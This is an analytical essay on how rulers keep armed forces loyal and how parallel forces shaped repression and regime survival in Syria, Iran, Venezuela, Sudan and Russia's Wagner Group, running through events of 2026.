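Bahrain's case seems to support his argument, but sect may not be the whole explanation even there. Holger Albrecht of the American University in Cairo found that the army's complicated organisation and the close monitoring of it during the uprising did more to prevent disobedience than its religious make-up. He also stresses the large number of foreign mercenaries in its ranks. Hired foreigners without local ties might well have obeyed whatever their religion, but because Bahrain recruited mostly Sunnis, there is no way to check.

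Silverman's *The Arab Military in the Arab Spring* examines five influences on the military's response in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria, including ethnic favouritism, two kinds of patronage and the perceived legitimacy of the order to shoot. Silverman rejects single-cause explanations. Six uprisings are too few to separate so many causes, particularly when most of the theories came after the outcomes were known. McLauchlin's theory is more impressive because it came before the uprisings, but later events in Syria went against it.

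### Syria from desertion to collapse

Early in 2012 Bellin warned that Assad would be in mortal danger if the revolt grew too large for his Alawite units and he had to rely on the army's Sunni majority. The revolt did grow too large for them, and soldiers deserted in great numbers, but the army survived. Ohl, Albrecht and Koehler (2015) found that the deserters helped create an armed rebellion without critically weakening the forces they had left.

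The rank of the deserters explains much of this. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, Syria's deserters came mostly from the lower ranks, while the top commanders stayed. Yemen lost entire units, including a division that left with its commander, Ali Mohsen. The Syrian government also posted conscripts far from their home towns and from Damascus, according to War on the Rocks, a publication on military affairs. Conscripts who deserted therefore had to cross much of the country to get home, and any who mutinied would be far from the palace.

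Assad replaced the missing men with foreigners. Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran supports, sent fighters, and Iran organised militias of Iraqis and Afghans. Russia began bombing the rebels in September 2015. By 2020 Assad had recovered most of the country.

On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked west of Aleppo. They took the city within three days and entered Damascus on 8 December, as Assad flew to Russia. Government troops fought for several days near Hama, but elsewhere most units abandoned their positions, and soldiers threw away their uniforms beside the road. The Fourth Division and the Republican Guard, which had kept the Assads in power for a generation, made no serious attempt to defend the capital.

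Assad's allies could no longer rescue him. Israel had killed much of Hezbollah's leadership that autumn, and Russia was fighting in Ukraine. Inflation had reduced an ordinary soldier's pay to a few tens of dollars a month. Assad announced a 50 percent raise on 4 December, but soldiers who expect the government to fall within days have little use for a promise of higher pay. The Fourth Division had for years made money from checkpoint tolls and captagon, an illegal amphetamine. Its men wanted to protect that income while the state lasted, but they had little reason to die for the state. The rebels also promised not to punish conscripts.

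The collapse of Assad's army in December 2024 looked like the kind McLauchlin expected in armies that serve for individual rewards. Most Alawite soldiers refused to fight on, but they did not join the rebels. Alawites had good reason to fear a rebel victory. In March 2025, after Assad loyalists attacked the new government's forces, fighters on the government's side killed about 1,400 people on the coast, most of them Alawite civilians. Belonging to the ruler's sect had kept Alawite soldiers from changing sides for thirteen years, but it did not keep them fighting once they thought the war was lost.

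### Iran's second army

Iran's revolutionaries came to power in 1979 because the army stood aside. The shah, Iran's monarch, had left the country in January, and on 11 February his generals declared the army neutral, partly because they feared that their conscripts would desert. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini and his followers inherited an army of about 400,000 men, whose officers had served the shah and had often trained in the United States. Khomeini and his followers also remembered 1953, when Iranian officers worked with American and British intelligence to overthrow a prime minister and restore the shah's power.

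In May 1979 Khomeini ordered his supporters' armed groups to merge into a single force, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Under the constitution adopted that year, the army defends the country's independence and territory, and the Guards defend the revolution. The new rulers also executed or dismissed thousands of military officers. In July 1980 the government uncovered a plot by air force officers to bomb Khomeini's house and seize power, which seemed to confirm its suspicions of the military.

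The war with Iraq, which began two months later, turned the Guards into a full army with tanks and artillery, and they later gained their own navy and air force. They also took control of the Basij, a volunteer militia that sent teenagers and old men into massed attacks on Iraqi positions. After the war the Basij became the Guards' network inside Iran, with branches in mosques, universities, factories and government offices. Members can get university places, loans and state jobs more easily. Officials claim it has many millions of members, but only a fraction could turn out against a crowd.

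Even the Guards were not always reliable. During riots in the city of Qazvin in 1994, local commanders reportedly refused to fire on the townspeople. The government brought in other forces and came to depend more on Basij battalions trained in riot control.

### The crackdowns of 2009 to 2026

Iran has faced four large waves of protest since 2009. The counts in the table below come from different sources, so they show the increase only roughly.

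| Protests | What set them off | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A disputed presidential election | 72 |
| 2019 | A rise in fuel prices | 300 to 1,500 |
| 2022–23 | The death of Mahsa Amini in police custody | At least 551 |
| 2025–26 | A collapse of the currency | 3,117 officially, more than 7,000 confirmed by activists |

In 2009 the Basij rode into crowds on motorcycles and mostly used clubs, but some fired from their bases. In 2019 security forces shot protesters in dozens of cities while the government cut off the internet. Amnesty International concluded in September 2026 that the 2022 crackdown had included crimes against humanity. It saw the "same hallmarks" on a wider scale in 2026, according to AFP's *Amnesty says Iran committed 'crimes against humanity' in crackdown on 2022 protests* (2026).

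Iran's latest protests began on 28 December 2025, and by 7 January a monitoring group had counted 45 dead protesters. The government shut down the internet and mobile networks the next evening. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran cited credible reports that security forces had orders for a "decisive" crackdown without restraint, according to UN News' *Fact-finding mission urges Iran to end protest violence and restore internet* (2026). Witnesses from smaller cities told the Center for Human Rights in Iran, an advocacy group based in New York, that orders to shoot to kill came between 8 and 9 p.m. on 8 January, and they described snipers and heavy machine guns (*Unreported Atrocities*, 2026). The Center names the Basij and the Guards as the main killers on 8 and 9 January.

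The UN mission published its findings in September, and the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026) summarises them. The mission interviewed 73 people and studied videos, satellite images and medical records. It found that security forces had killed people in all 31 provinces, often after firing tear gas and then metal pellets at protesters who posed no imminent threat. More than 700 people went to one Tehran hospital with eye injuries between 8 and 10 January. Some men fired rifles from rooftops, and witnesses saw people shot from behind as they fled.

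No one has established how many people died. The government's figure is 3,117, including members of the security forces. HRANA, a news agency run by Iranian activists abroad, had confirmed at least 7,015 deaths by February, including around 200 members of the security forces, and was still checking more than 11,000 other cases. Estimates of 30,000 or more come from networks of doctors and from leaked documents that outsiders have not been able to examine. Mint's *Iran admits 3,000 protest deaths* reports that the Associated Press could not verify the government's total when it was first released because of the internet shutdown. The UN mission gave no total but found "strong grounds to believe" that the number was significantly higher than the government's. A toll of at least 7,000 is well supported, and one several times higher remains possible.

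The evidence on foreign militias is weaker. *Der Spiegel* reported in 2009 that Iran had recruited 5,000 Hezbollah fighters against protesters, and similar reports followed in later crackdowns. In January 2026 an Iraqi source told CNN that nearly 5,000 militiamen had crossed into Iran over several weeks. According to another report, recruits received $600 each. Witnesses heard some of the men speaking Arabic, but millions of Iranians speak it too. Iraqi fighters probably did enter Iran, but their numbers and part in the killing remain unproven. The government may have wanted them because it doubted that Iranians would shoot Iranians, or because it had too few men to handle protests in about 200 cities.

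Iranian forces did most of the shooting, as far as the evidence shows, and no unit of any size is known to have joined the protesters. Ethnic recruitment cannot explain this, since most Guardsmen and most protesters are Shia Muslims and many on both sides are Persian. Iran's rulers had a parallel force large enough to fight without the regular army, whereas Bellin assumed that a mass uprising overwhelms the police and leaves the ruler's fate to the army. Under Bou Nassif's theory, the army has some reason to resent the Guards, but that matters less when the ruler does not need the army to fire on crowds.

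### The price of the Guards

The Guards' rewards have grown with their power. After the war with Iraq, the government gave their engineers reconstruction work, and their construction company, Khatam al-Anbiya, later built dams, railways and gas facilities. In 2009 a consortium with ties to the Guards bought a controlling share of the national telecommunications company for nearly $8 billion. Reuters reported in late 2024 that the Guards controlled up to half of Iran's oil exports, much of which the country sells secretly to avoid American sanctions. Estimates of their share of the whole economy vary so widely that none is reliable.

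They have also used force to protect their business. In May 2004 they closed Tehran's new international airport on its opening day because a Turkish company had the contract to run it. They called the contract a security risk, and the government cancelled it.

The Guards' political influence grew in much the same way. During student protests in 1999, 24 Guard commanders wrote to the reformist president, Mohammad Khatami, that their patience was running out. Former Guardsmen later filled cabinets and seats in parliament. A force with its own army, intelligence service and income would have a good chance of succeeding in a coup, so rulers must give it a great deal to keep it loyal. Iran's clerics have given the Guards contracts and a share in government.

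This wealth ties the Guards to the regime more closely than the Egyptian army's businesses tied the army to Mubarak. Any government in Cairo would want a national army, but a new government in Tehran might abolish the Guards and put their commanders on trial. Those commanders have even more to fear from a change of regime because of the killings of January 2026.

On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed the Guards' commander and Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. In early March the clerics of the Assembly of Experts chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. Mojtaba had served with the Guards in the war with Iraq and reportedly directed the Basij from 2009. The conflict with the United States was still going on in September, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

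Outside observers have speculated since the strikes that a council of Guards commanders really runs the country, though nobody has confirmed this. But Mojtaba Khamenei needs the Guards against both a foreign enemy and his own population, so he cannot easily refuse what they ask for.

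## Venezuela after its generals refused orders in 2002

An elected government built Venezuela's parallel forces, unlike Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which came out of a revolution. Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in a free election in 1998. In April 2002 his generals refused to send troops against a crowd, and he lost power for two days. Over the following years he and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, placed a militia, armed civilians, Cuban-trained spies and a new police unit alongside the army. Maduro needed these forces more than Chávez had, because he governed through an economic collapse and could not count on winning elections.

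### April 2002

On 11 April 2002 hundreds of thousands of Chávez's opponents marched towards the presidential palace in Caracas. Gunfire broke out nearby, and 19 people died, including supporters of both sides. The same day, Chávez ordered the army to carry out Plan Ávila, a 1960s contingency plan for sending soldiers into the capital. An earlier government had used it against riots in 1989, and soldiers and police had killed hundreds of people. This time General Manuel Rosendo, who headed the armed forces' unified command, and General Efraín Vásquez Velasco, the army commander, refused.

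A group of generals then went to Chávez and suggested that he resign, according to American diplomats' recollections in ADST's *Ousted from office for 47 hours* (2022). Before dawn, his most senior general announced on television that Chávez had agreed. Officers took Chávez into custody and installed Pedro Carmona, the head of the main business federation, who immediately dissolved parliament and the Supreme Court.

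The generals' defenders say the refusal was constitutional. Chávez's own 1999 constitution bans the use of firearms to control peaceful demonstrations and holds officials liable for violating people's rights even on a superior's orders. In their account, Chávez then resigned and left a power vacuum that somebody had to fill. The Supreme Court took this view in August 2002, when it dropped the case against four senior officers. General Francisco Usón, a minister in Chávez's government at the time, partly supports this account in *Six years on* (2008), published by the opposition-leaning blog Caracas Chronicles. He recalled that the officers who had been plotting commanded no troops and that the army's leaders were improvising. He also said Chávez agreed to resign if he and his family could leave safely for Cuba.

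Chávez's supporters call the episode a coup, and he always denied having resigned. American intelligence had reported on 6 April that officers were planning to overthrow him and might exploit unrest at a demonstration. Even if he had validly resigned, the vice-president, Diosdado Cabello, would have become president, not Carmona.

Each account is right about part of what happened. The generals had good legal grounds for keeping soldiers away from the marchers, and some may have intended nothing beyond that. Detaining the president and installing Carmona was a coup, even if the men who did it had not planned it.

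Carmona lasted about a day because most of the army would not serve him. Paratroopers at Maracay, west of Caracas, declared their support for Chávez, the presidential guard retook the palace, and crowds came out of the poor districts. Private television stations suppressed the news that the new government was collapsing, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The April Crisis Revisited* (2004). Chávez was back in the palace early on 14 April. His supporters later counted only about 200 plotters among 8,000 officers, so a small minority in the right posts had been enough to remove him.

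### Purges, promotions and armed civilians

Chávez began by purging military intelligence, where senior officials had joined the coup, and other top ranks of the armed forces, according to *How Cuba Taught Venezuela*, a Reuters investigation (Berwick, 2019). He made Hugo Carvajal, who had taken part in the 1992 coup attempt, second in command of the intelligence service and promoted him to director within two years. Other opponents identified themselves in October 2002, when 14 officers occupied a square in eastern Caracas and called on their colleagues to help force Chávez out. At least 102 more officers joined them. When a strike stopped the oil industry that winter, the government dismissed more than 18,000 employees of the state oil company.

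Officers who had saved Chávez could also lose his trust. Raúl Baduel, who commanded the paratroopers in 2002, became defence minister but in 2007 opposed Chávez's attempt to abolish term limits. He went to prison in 2009 and died in custody in 2021.

Chávez and Maduro also promoted many officers. The armed forces now have some 2,000 generals, who control large business interests and scattered groups of poorly paid troops, according to AsiaOne's *Venezuela's acting president replaces long-time defence minister with intelligence head*, a Reuters report from March 2026. A general with few soldiers would struggle to carry out a coup and could lose a profitable business by trying.

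From 2005 Chávez turned the military reserve into the Bolivarian Militia, made up of part-time civilian volunteers who answered to the president. Its official purpose was to resist an American invasion. Maduro claimed in 2025 that it had 4.5 million members, but outside estimates are a few hundred thousand at most. Without tanks or artillery, the militia could not have stopped a rebel army brigade and would have failed Quinlivan's test for a parallel force. It was more useful for filling rallies and monitoring neighbourhoods.

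The colectivos are armed civilian groups that support the government and often ride motorcycles. Some grew out of left-wing guerrilla groups that were active long before Chávez took office. They control parts of poor districts and have attacked protesters, although the government denies directing the violence. The UN human rights office examined 124 deaths connected to the 2017 protests. It attributed at least 46 to the security forces and 27 to colectivos, and could not determine who was responsible for the rest.

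### Cuban spies in the barracks

After losing the 2007 referendum on term limits, Chávez asked Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, for advice. Three former advisers told Berwick that Castro told him to take absolute control of the military. On 26 May 2008 the two countries' defence ministries signed two agreements, which Berwick has seen. Under the first, Cuba would help restructure Venezuela's military intelligence service and train groups of up to 40 of its officers in Havana for as long as three months. The second set up a committee of eight Cuban military experts, who would send advisers to inspect units and train soldiers.

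Cuban instructors told the trainees that their job was now to infiltrate and control their own armed forces. In 2011 the service took its current name, the Directorate General of Military Counterintelligence, or DGCIM. Its agents lived in barracks, some posing as ordinary soldiers. They compiled files on anyone who seemed disloyal and tapped senior commanders' telephones. The service grew from a few hundred agents early in Chávez's presidency to at least 1,500 by 2019.

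The arrest of Lieutenant Colonel Igbert Marín, who commanded an army brigade in Caracas, in March 2018 shows how little it took to come under suspicion. Officials accused him and eight other officers of conspiring, while he said they were old academy classmates who had met socially. According to his lawyers, agents handcuffed him to a chair and put a bag filled with tear gas over his head. He then spent 78 days without contact with his family. Estimates of how many military personnel the government was holding by 2019 range from 200 to more than 300.

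Cuba's foreign minister denied that his country trained or controlled Venezuela's forces. Berwick's evidence is stronger than the denial because it includes the agreements themselves and interviews with dozens of people. UN investigators, quoted in Center for Free Cuba's *Cuba's links to Iran, Venezuela and Russia*, also saw written agreements that gave Cuba a formal role in restructuring the service, the earliest of which they dated to 2006.

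Venezuela sent Cuba at least 55,000 barrels of oil a day from 2000, worth more than $21 billion by 2019. The oil paid for thousands of Cuban doctors and teachers as well as security help, so nobody can say what the security help alone cost. Cuba depended heavily on the oil, which gave its government a strong reason to keep Chávez and Maduro in power. But the scholar Brian Fonseca told BNN Bloomberg (2019) that the relationship was already weakening.

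### The FAES killings

In 2017 Maduro launched the Special Action Forces, or FAES, a national police unit that was supposed to fight gangs and terrorism. In 2019 the UN human rights office reported that the government's own count showed 5,287 people killed for "resistance to authority" during security operations in 2018. The figure covers every force involved, but the office singled out FAES and asked the government to disband it. Relatives of men who were killed described officers in black, without name badges, who separated young men from their families, shot them, and planted weapons or drugs to suggest a gunfight. The government rejected the report as biased.

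A separate UN fact-finding mission concluded in 2020 that some of the security forces' killings and torture were crimes against humanity. It had reasonable grounds to believe that Maduro and his interior and defence ministers knew about these crimes. The government later dissolved FAES, but the mission reported in 2023 that a new police unit used the same methods and had some of the same commanders.

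Most of the victims were young men in poor districts, many of which had once voted heavily for Chávez. FAES raids made people in those districts afraid to protest, but they did not protect Maduro from his generals.

### Why the army stayed with Maduro in 2019

In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of the opposition-controlled parliament, declared himself acting president on the grounds that Maduro's re-election had been a sham. Most Western democracies recognised him. He offered an amnesty to soldiers who changed sides, and on 30 April he stood beside an air base in Caracas with a few dozen soldiers and called on the rest to rise up, but hardly any did. Over a thousand soldiers and police officers crossed into Colombia that year, but they left as individuals, not as units.

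An opposition official who had tried to arrange talks with commanders told Berwick, "We have nothing to offer to convince them." The risks of plotting suggest why. Surveillance lowers a plot's chance of success, and torture raises the penalty for failure. If, for illustration, a plot has a 10% chance of success and failure means a loss of 100, an officer expects to gain only if success is worth more than 900, even if the government pays him nothing. An amnesty would have fallen far short of what officers needed. Many generals also had businesses to protect, and some faced American sanctions.

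The head of the civilian intelligence service defected to Guaidó on 30 April. He could not bring the army with him, and the DGCIM, which reported to Maduro separately, stayed in place. Maduro had the same advantage as Asad in Syria, who never relied on a single security service.

### Elections, courts and the press

Venezuela became less democratic over the same years, mostly through decisions by judges and officials. In 2004 Chávez's majority in parliament enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters. The next year the court annulled the ruling that had cleared the four officers. In 2007 the government refused to renew the broadcasting licence of RCTV, a popular television channel that had backed the coup. The opposition won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2015, but the court blocked most of what the new majority tried to do. In July 2024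 the electoral council declared Maduro re-elected without publishing detailed results. The opposition collected tally sheets from most polling stations, and these showed that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won by a wide margin.

The parallel forces did not cause most of this. The government packed the court four years before it signed the agreements with Cuba, and high oil prices helped Chávez win real majorities. The regular National Guard, which belongs to the armed forces, did much of the street repression in 2014 and 2017, so Maduro might have kept control of the streets without colectivos.

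The DGCIM probably made the most difference. The economy shrank by more than 75 percent between 2013 and 2021, according to Seelke's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy*, and soldiers went hungry along with everyone else. Given Venezuela's history of coups, a collapse on that scale would normally have tempted some commander to act. Several groups of officers did try to plot, but the DGCIM's surveillance stopped them from growing. This protected a government that stayed in power by ignoring the results of elections it lost. The men who served in these forces also had reason to fear an honest vote count, since a new government might prosecute them.

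Some scholars see a similar danger in older democracies. Erica De Bruin, who wrote a book on counterbalancing, argued in January 2026 that the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, fits many but not all definitions of a paramilitary force. The Trump administration had sent large numbers of immigration agents into Los Angeles, Chicago, Minneapolis and other cities, and National Guard troops into some of them. The administration says that the agents enforce laws Congress passed and that the troops protect the agents from violent protesters. American courts can still stop such deployments. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let the government deploy the Guard around Chicago.

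### The capture of Maduro

American aircraft began bombing targets in and around Caracas shortly before 2 a.m. on 3 January 2026. Special forces seized Maduro and his wife at Fuerte Tiuna, the capital's main military base, and flew them out to face drug charges in New York. Diario de Pernambuco's *Chefe do Pentágono anuncia acordo de cooperação militar dos EUA* (2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, later said the raid took 48 minutes and no Americans died. The article puts the total killed in Caracas at about a hundred.

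Cuba published the names of 32 of its dead from the US capture of Maduro, and Venezuela at first listed 23 military dead, according to AFP's *55 Cuban, Venezuelan troops killed during US capture of Maduro* (2026). *Maduro's Capture Deepens Strain in Venezuela-Cuba Ties* (Guevara, 2026) reports that 21 of the Cubans belonged to the interior ministry and 11 to the armed forces. *Venezuela Signs Military Agreement With US as Hegseth Celebrates January 3 Attack*, from the pro-Chávez site Orinoco Tribune, gives a later figure of 47 Venezuelan military dead.

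Cuba's government said its men had been protecting Maduro and died in combat or in the bombing. Venezuela's defence minister, Vladimir Padrino, said the Americans had killed much of Maduro's security team "in cold blood". Gámez Torres notes in *Cuba says 32 of its 'combatants' were killed in US raid* that the two accounts seem to conflict. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, claimed that Maduro had no Venezuelan bodyguards. That is probably an exaggeration, since Padrino was speaking of Venezuela's own presidential guard. On the available evidence, the Cubans stayed loyal to the end, but Maduro had hired them to protect him from his own officers, and they could do little to stop American special forces.

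The army put up hardly any organised defence. A serviceman quoted in MercoPress' *Venezuelan serviceman recounts U.S. strike that disabled air defenses before Maduro capture* (2026) said the attack had blinded the radars and left no time to respond. Verkkouutiset's *Venezuelan venäläiset aseet eivät toimineet USA:n iskiessä* reports that American officials told the *New York Times* that Venezuela's Russian-made missile systems were not operational, and that satellite images suggest some were still in storage. A former CIA station chief blamed corruption, poor maintenance and sanctions. Coup-proofing may have contributed by rewarding loyalty over skill, but a better army would probably also have lost to American jamming and air power.

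The militia, which existed to resist such an attack, played no known part in the fighting. A week later the US State Department warned that colectivos were stopping cars and searching them for Americans. Padrino had promised on television to resist foreign troops, but he cooperated with the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who became acting president and accepted most American demands.

Rodríguez quickly put her own people in charge of the forces closest to her. On 6 January she gave General Gustavo González López command of both the presidential guard and the DGCIM, according to AP's *Venezuela’s acting president names new defense chief to replace longtime Maduro loyalist* (2026). Sources told Reuters that she did so to counter Cabello, now interior minister, who has close ties to the security services and the colectivos. In March she replaced Padrino as defence minister with González López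 and gave the guard and the DGCIM to two different officers. She also changed the high command, including the head of the militia, as NTN24's *Delcy Rodríguez anunció la nueva cúpula militar del régimen en Venezuela* reports.

By August, only one of the 29 regional defence commanders still held the post he had before the raid, according to *Delcy Rodríguez reconfiguró casi todo el mando militar territorial en Venezuela* (Barráez, 2026). But some of the new National Guard commanders in important states have links to Cabello (Barráez, *Purga de comandantes en Venezuela*, 2026), so Rodríguez does not control all the forces equally.

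She also depends on the United States much as Maduro depended on Cuba. On 18 November Hegseth announced an agreement in Caracas on joint training and intelligence sharing and called Venezuela "a compliant security partner", according to WFTV's *US and Venezuela sign a deal to reestablish military ties*. Últimas Noticias' *Ministro González López* (2026) reports that González López's ministry insisted that command of the armed forces would remain Venezuelan. American officials have suggested that Venezuela could hold elections in late 2027 or early 2028. The UN said in March that the machinery of repression was still intact, so the winner may have to take over the DGCIM, the militia and the colectivos from the people who built them.

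## Sudan's Rapid Support Forces and Russia's Wagner Group

Sudan's generals overthrew President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019 and inherited a parallel force, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). Four years later they were at war with it. By then the RSF had perhaps 100,000 men, a gold business and foreign allies. In June 2023, ten weeks after that war began, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and sent a column towards Moscow, which turned back the same day. Both forces had developed outside the regular army, and both fought it after the government tried to bring them under its control.

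### Militias for Darfur

Bashir had taken power in a military coup in 1989. When rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, attacked government bases in 2003, he could not count on his army because many of its soldiers came from Darfur. His government armed militias, which became known as the Janjaweed, from the region's Arab herding groups. They burned Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa villages while the air force carried out bombing raids. The United Nations later estimated that about 300,000 people had died of violence, hunger and disease.

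The militias were cheap because their men could take land and loot, but the government still had to keep them loyal. In 2007 Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a young commander and former camel trader known as Hemedti, mutinied over unpaid wages and talked to the rebels. He returned to the government's side after it offered him money and ranks for his men.

In 2013 the government formed the RSF from fighters like these and put Hemedti in command. The intelligence service controlled the force until a 2017 law attached it to the army, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2023). Sudan Tribune's *Sudan dissolves paramilitary RSF, abolishes its controversial law* (2023) explains that the law made the RSF subject to the Armed Forces Law but put it under the president's direct command. Bashir could therefore use the RSF to check both the army and the intelligence service, and he stationed some of its units around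 Khartoum, the capital.

### Gold and the war in Yemen

Hemedti soon had money that did not come from Bashir. In late 2017 his men arrested Musa Hilal, a rival Janjaweed leader who controlled gold mines at Jebel Amer in North Darfur, and the RSF took over the mines. Al Gunade, a company that Hemedti's family owns, traded the gold.

In *Secret documents reveal financial network supporting Sudan's most powerful militia* (2019), the campaign group Global Witness traced some of the money using leaked bank and company records. An RSF spreadsheet showed that the force spent $40 million in early 2019 on satellite phones, computers, other equipment and more than 1,000 vehicles, mostly Toyota pick-ups and Land Cruisers, models on which the RSF often mounts machine guns. A company in the United Arab Emirates, apparently a front run by one of Hemedti's brothers, had paid $11 million into what seems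 to have been an RSF account in Abu Dhabi.

Hemedti also earned money by sending men abroad. Saudi Arabia and the UAE went to war in Yemen in 2015 and wanted ground troops whose deaths would not upset their own citizens. Sudan sent thousands, many of them from the RSF. Global Witness cites reports that the UAE paid the RSF for these fighters. By 2019 Hemedti claimed to have given Sudan's central bank $1 billion. Nobody has confirmed the sum, but few militia commanders could have made such a claim credibly.

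"Independent finances mean independent militias," said Richard Kent, a campaigner at Global Witness. Bashir could not keep Hemedti loyal by threatening to stop his pay, and every truck Hemedti bought improved his chances if he turned against the government.

### Partners in two coups

Protests over bread prices spread across Sudan in December 2018, and on 6 April 2019 a huge crowd camped outside army headquarters in Khartoum. Bashir wanted the security forces to clear it. Hemedti later said he had refused. On 11 April, Hemedti and the army's leaders removed Bashir together, although their forces were supposed to check one another.

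Hemedti had not turned against Bashir out of sympathy for the protesters. On 3 June armed men attacked the protesters' camp and massacred about 120 people. Many witnesses accused the RSF and the police. A month later the ruling military council, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, removed the article that made the RSF subject to the Armed Forces Law. According to Sudan Tribune, this made the RSF an independent force. Yet that December Burhan told soldiers that the RSF was an integral part of the army, according to Dabanga's *Rapid Support Forces are an integral part of the Sudanese army* (2019).

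In August 2019 the generals agreed to share power with civilians until elections. Burhan chaired the new Sovereign Council, and Hemedti became his deputy. By June 2021 Hemedti, a militia commander, was helping to decide what the army did. When the government announced a joint security force that month, he signed the decision that placed army units in it alongside his own (Human Rights Watch 2021).

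Burhan and Hemedti staged a second coup together on 25 October 2021, arresting the civilian prime minister and other officials. Both stood to lose if civilians took over the chair of the council and investigated the companies their forces owned. But the two forces were also competing for business through those companies. *Gold and the war in Sudan* (Soliman and Baldo 2025), which is based on more than 30 interviews and on fieldwork in Sudan and neighbouring countries, concludes that rivalry over gold was an important factor in both the coup and the later war.

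### The argument over the merger

Protests continued after the coup, foreign aid stopped, and Hemedti publicly called the coup a mistake. In December 2022 the generals signed an outline agreement with civilian parties to restore civilian rule and merge the RSF into the army, but it left the timetable open. The army wanted the merger finished in about two years, while the RSF asked for ten. In the meantime, Burhan wanted the RSF under the army's commander-in-chief, while Hemedti wanted to answer to a civilian head of state.

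The parties missed two deadlines for a final agreement in early April 2023. The army and the RSF both moved troops, and the RSF sent men to an air base at Merowe, north of the capital. On 15 April fighting broke out in Khartoum. Each side says the other fired first, and the army calls the fighting an attempted coup by the RSF.

The war might have happened even without the merger plan, since Soliman and Baldo's evidence suggests the two forces would have kept competing for gold. But any merger would eventually have ended Hemedti's separate command, and the fighting began within days of the second missed deadline.

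### War without a victor

The army had aircraft and tanks, but for decades it had left much of the ground fighting to militias. The RSF had far more infantry in Khartoum and soon held most of the city.

Burhan tried to cut off the RSF's money. The government suspended RSF fighters' salaries in April 2023, and Burhan froze the force's bank accounts in May and formally dissolved it in September. A central bank circular from the day of the dissolution, obtained by Sudan Tribune, ordered the seizure of funds belonging to 22 RSF companies. These measures would have crippled a force that depended on a state budget, but the RSF fought on because it sold its gold abroad, mainly in the UAE. Soliman and Baldo call the UAE the RSF's key backer, while the UAE says its role in Sudan is purely humanitarian. Egypt is the army's key backer.

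The army retook Khartoum in March 2025. That October, after a siege of about eighteen months, the RSF captured El Fasher, the last large city in Darfur outside its control. Its fighters killed thousands of people there. Hemedti by then headed a rival government based in Nyala, in South Darfur. In June 2026 he ordered the creation of a "new national army" made up of the RSF and allied rebel groups, as The National (2026) reported.

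Late in 2026 the army was slowly gaining ground in the west. It had retaken more than 30 towns and villages in the Kordofan region since the start of November and was within about 60 kilometres of Al Nuhud, a trading city under RSF control, according to The National's *Al Burhan's forces push towards RSF stronghold* (2026). The RSF was making small gains in the south-east, according to Hendawi's *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (2026). In October Burhan ruled out negotiations (allAfrica's *East Africa*, 2026). On 2 December the UAE left the Quad, which had led efforts to end the war and also included the United States, Saudi Arabia and Egypt (Arab News' *UAE withdraws from Quad grouping set up to end war in Sudan*).

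Counts of the dead differ mainly in what they include. The National cites a figure of at least 59,000 killed. The conflict monitor ACLED had recorded 52,904 deaths by June 2026, according to the UK Home Office, but it counts only deaths it can link to particular acts of violence and calls its figures a minimum. Nzuki's *The Sudan War in 10 Charts* reports estimates of 150,000 to 400,000 deaths, which try to include those from hunger and lack of medical care. Drones have become the main danger to civilians, causing more than 1,630 of the 2,230 civilian deaths that the UN human rights office verified between January and October 2026.

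The International Organization for Migration counted about 8.6 million displaced people inside Sudan in October 2026 and about 4.7 million who had crossed into neighbouring countries since the war began (allAfrica's *Sudan*). The total of 13.3 million is close to The National's figure of 14 million. But some 2.2 million of these people were already displaced before the war began in April 2023, so the war accounts for roughly 11 million. Another 5.4 million people have returned home, more than half of them to Khartoum state.

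Hemedti now has trouble keeping his own commanders loyal. The RSF grew by letting local militia leaders share in what it captured, but it has lost the richer parts of the country. ACLED's *How is RSF infighting reshaping the war in Sudan?* describes two senior commanders' defection to the army and links it to the shrinking spoils. Both belonged to the Arab group at the core of the RSF, but kinship did not keep them loyal. The army won one of them over by using Musa Hilal, his former commander, as a go-between.

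Burhan also depends on armed groups outside the army, including former Darfur rebels. In August 2025 he ordered all these groups to come under the Armed Forces Act, according to Sudans Post's *Burhan orders supporting forces to fall under SAF legal code* (2025). If he wins, he may face another dispute over merging forces into the army.

### Russia's deniable army

Russia had a strong regular army and used Wagner for a different reason, to send armed men abroad without answering for what they did or how many of them died. Wagner appeared in 2014 in eastern Ukraine, where Russia was fighting without admitting it. Dmitry Utkin, a former military intelligence officer, commanded its men, and Yevgeny Prigozhin, a St Petersburg businessman who had grown rich on state catering contracts, ran the company. The Kremlin could disown Wagner because Russian law bans mercenaries and Prigozhin denied any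 link to the group until September 2022.

A battle in eastern Syria in February 2018 showed how useful this was. American aircraft and artillery killed many fighters, including Wagner men, who had attacked a base where US troops were stationed. Moscow said that no Russian servicemen had taken part, so it did not need to retaliate.

Wagner also funded part of its own operations. A Prigozhin company reportedly received a quarter of the output from oil and gas fields that Wagner fighters recaptured in Syria. Other Prigozhin companies mined gold in the Central African Republic and, from 2017, in Sudan, where Wagner dealt with both the government and the RSF.

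By the summer of 2022 Russia was short of infantry in Ukraine, and President Vladimir Putin wanted to put off conscripting civilians, so Prigozhin toured prisons to recruit for Wagner. He offered convicts a pardon if they survived six months at the front, and close to 50,000 accepted. Their freedom depended on him, much as a slave soldier's career depended on his master, although only Putin could sign the pardons. Wagner sent the convicts into repeated assaults on Bakhmut, a town in eastern Ukraine, and killed men who deserted. Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service analysed leaked payment records and found that about 19,500 Wagner men died in the battle, more than 17,000 of them prisoners.

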